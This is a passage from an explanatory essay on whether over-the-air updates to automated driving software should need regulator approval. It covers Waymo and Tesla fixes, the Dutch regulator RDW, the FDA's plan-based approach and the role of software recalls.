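The main argument against requiring approval for every update is that cars keep their known faults while they wait. Waymo's school bus fault led to about 1.7 known tickets a week, so a six-week examination of the urgent fix might have led to another ten. Paul reported that Tesla says version 15 of its software, which it began sending to selected customers in November 2026, handles safety-critical situations 25 times better than the previous version. If that is even roughly right, a long examination could lead to more deaths, though RDW stresses that the American and European versions are not comparable.

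Examiners may also be unable to find the faults that matter. Even if RDW had used all of its 1,000 test runs on a single situation and seen no failures, the software could still fail there about three times in a thousand. The runs were spread over city traffic, country roads and extreme weather, so they provide much less evidence about each. A maker that updates its software every six weeks would release 13 versions during an 18-month examination. Nolte and colleagues add that authorities need enough technical expertise to write workable rules.

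Supporters of outside approval can cite cases in which makers judged their own fixes. Waymo's cars returned to freeways in the summer of 2026 with software that the company considered ready, and in the autumn they entered closed lanes again. *Over-the-Air Updates Should Be Subject to Type Approval* (Abuelsamid, 2019) describes an older case, in which Tesla updated the Model 3's braking in 2018 after a poor review in Consumer Reports. In the magazine's next test, the car stopped much better on dry roads, so the update was probably an improvement. But nobody reran the full set of certification tests to check whether the car still met the braking standard in every other condition.

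Makers' statistics also need outside scrutiny. Tesla long claimed that its cars were ten times safer with Full Self-Driving than the average vehicle, and later lowered the figure to seven. Clubic's *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens* reports that Tesla counted only crashes in which airbags inflated for its own cars, but every crash that required a tow truck for the comparison group. A European study by the company compared cars driven by its engineers with cars driven by their owners. The study used signs such as horn use and hard braking instead of crash rates, because the engineers had driven too little to give one. Reuters showed Tesla's studies to seven road safety researchers, and none found proof that the system saves lives.

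An authority's judgement may not be fully independent. According to emails obtained by Reuters and described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla pressed the Dutch regulator, RDW, to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. Tesla also encouraged customers to write to regulators. RDW insists that it did extensive investigation of its own, but it withholds some of the evidence as commercially sensitive. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, therefore had to ask RDW to explain its decision.

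Each side is probably right about different updates. A long examination would add little for an urgent repair to one known fault, but much more for a retrained planner that could change how the car drives everywhere. Abuelsamid accepts that type approval may be too slow for safety and security fixes, and wants makers and regulators to write rules that allow for urgency. Regulation 156 already separates updates by whether they affect an approved system, but almost any change to a learned driving system might do so, so most of these changes would go to the authority.

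Regulators could also treat changes that restrict a car's driving differently from changes that expand it. A maker could withdraw its cars from freeways or lower their speed at once, but would need approval to reverse the change. This would let the maker respond quickly without letting it decide alone when the danger is over. California's freeway ban has much the same effect for Waymo. The rule wouldn't suit every repair, since stopping more often can be dangerous too.

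The US Food and Drug Administration offers a model for routine changes. It can approve a maker's plan for updating a medical device that uses AI, including the expected changes and the tests they must pass. Updates that stay within the plan need no further approval. For a car, such a plan might allow retraining to recognise more kinds of construction sign, as long as the new version passes a set of scenarios that the regulator keeps secret. The tests would still miss side effects that nobody thought to check for.

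### Recalls of software that is no longer on the road

Elon Musk has called the word "recall" anachronistic for an over-the-air update. To most people it suggests a trip to the workshop, but their car may already have the repair by the time they hear about the recall. Waymo filed its school bus recall more than three weeks after updating the last car. Tesla began sending out a repair for failing power steering in October 2023 and filed the recall in February 2025, according to 界面新闻's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026). An owner who read about the recall in 2025 could easily have thought the car was still dangerous.

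But a recall also creates a legal record. The maker has to describe the defect, identify the affected vehicles, say when it learned of the problem, and report on the repair. Much of what the public knows about Waymo's August 2025 release comes from a recall report filed after the software was no longer in use. A recall also gives NHTSA a stated remedy to check. In the power steering case, the agency closed its investigation after complaints fell and said it would keep monitoring the remedy, according to The EV Report.

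A new name, such as "safety update", could avoid the confusion while keeping these duties. Without the duties, makers could fix dangerous faults through ordinary updates and never explain what had gone wrong. NHTSA raised this concern in the Autopilot query. Tesla had released two further updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA asked how many crashes Tesla had expected each update to prevent, how many each had prevented, and whether Tesla would file a recall for either. If Tesla wouldn't, it had to explain why.
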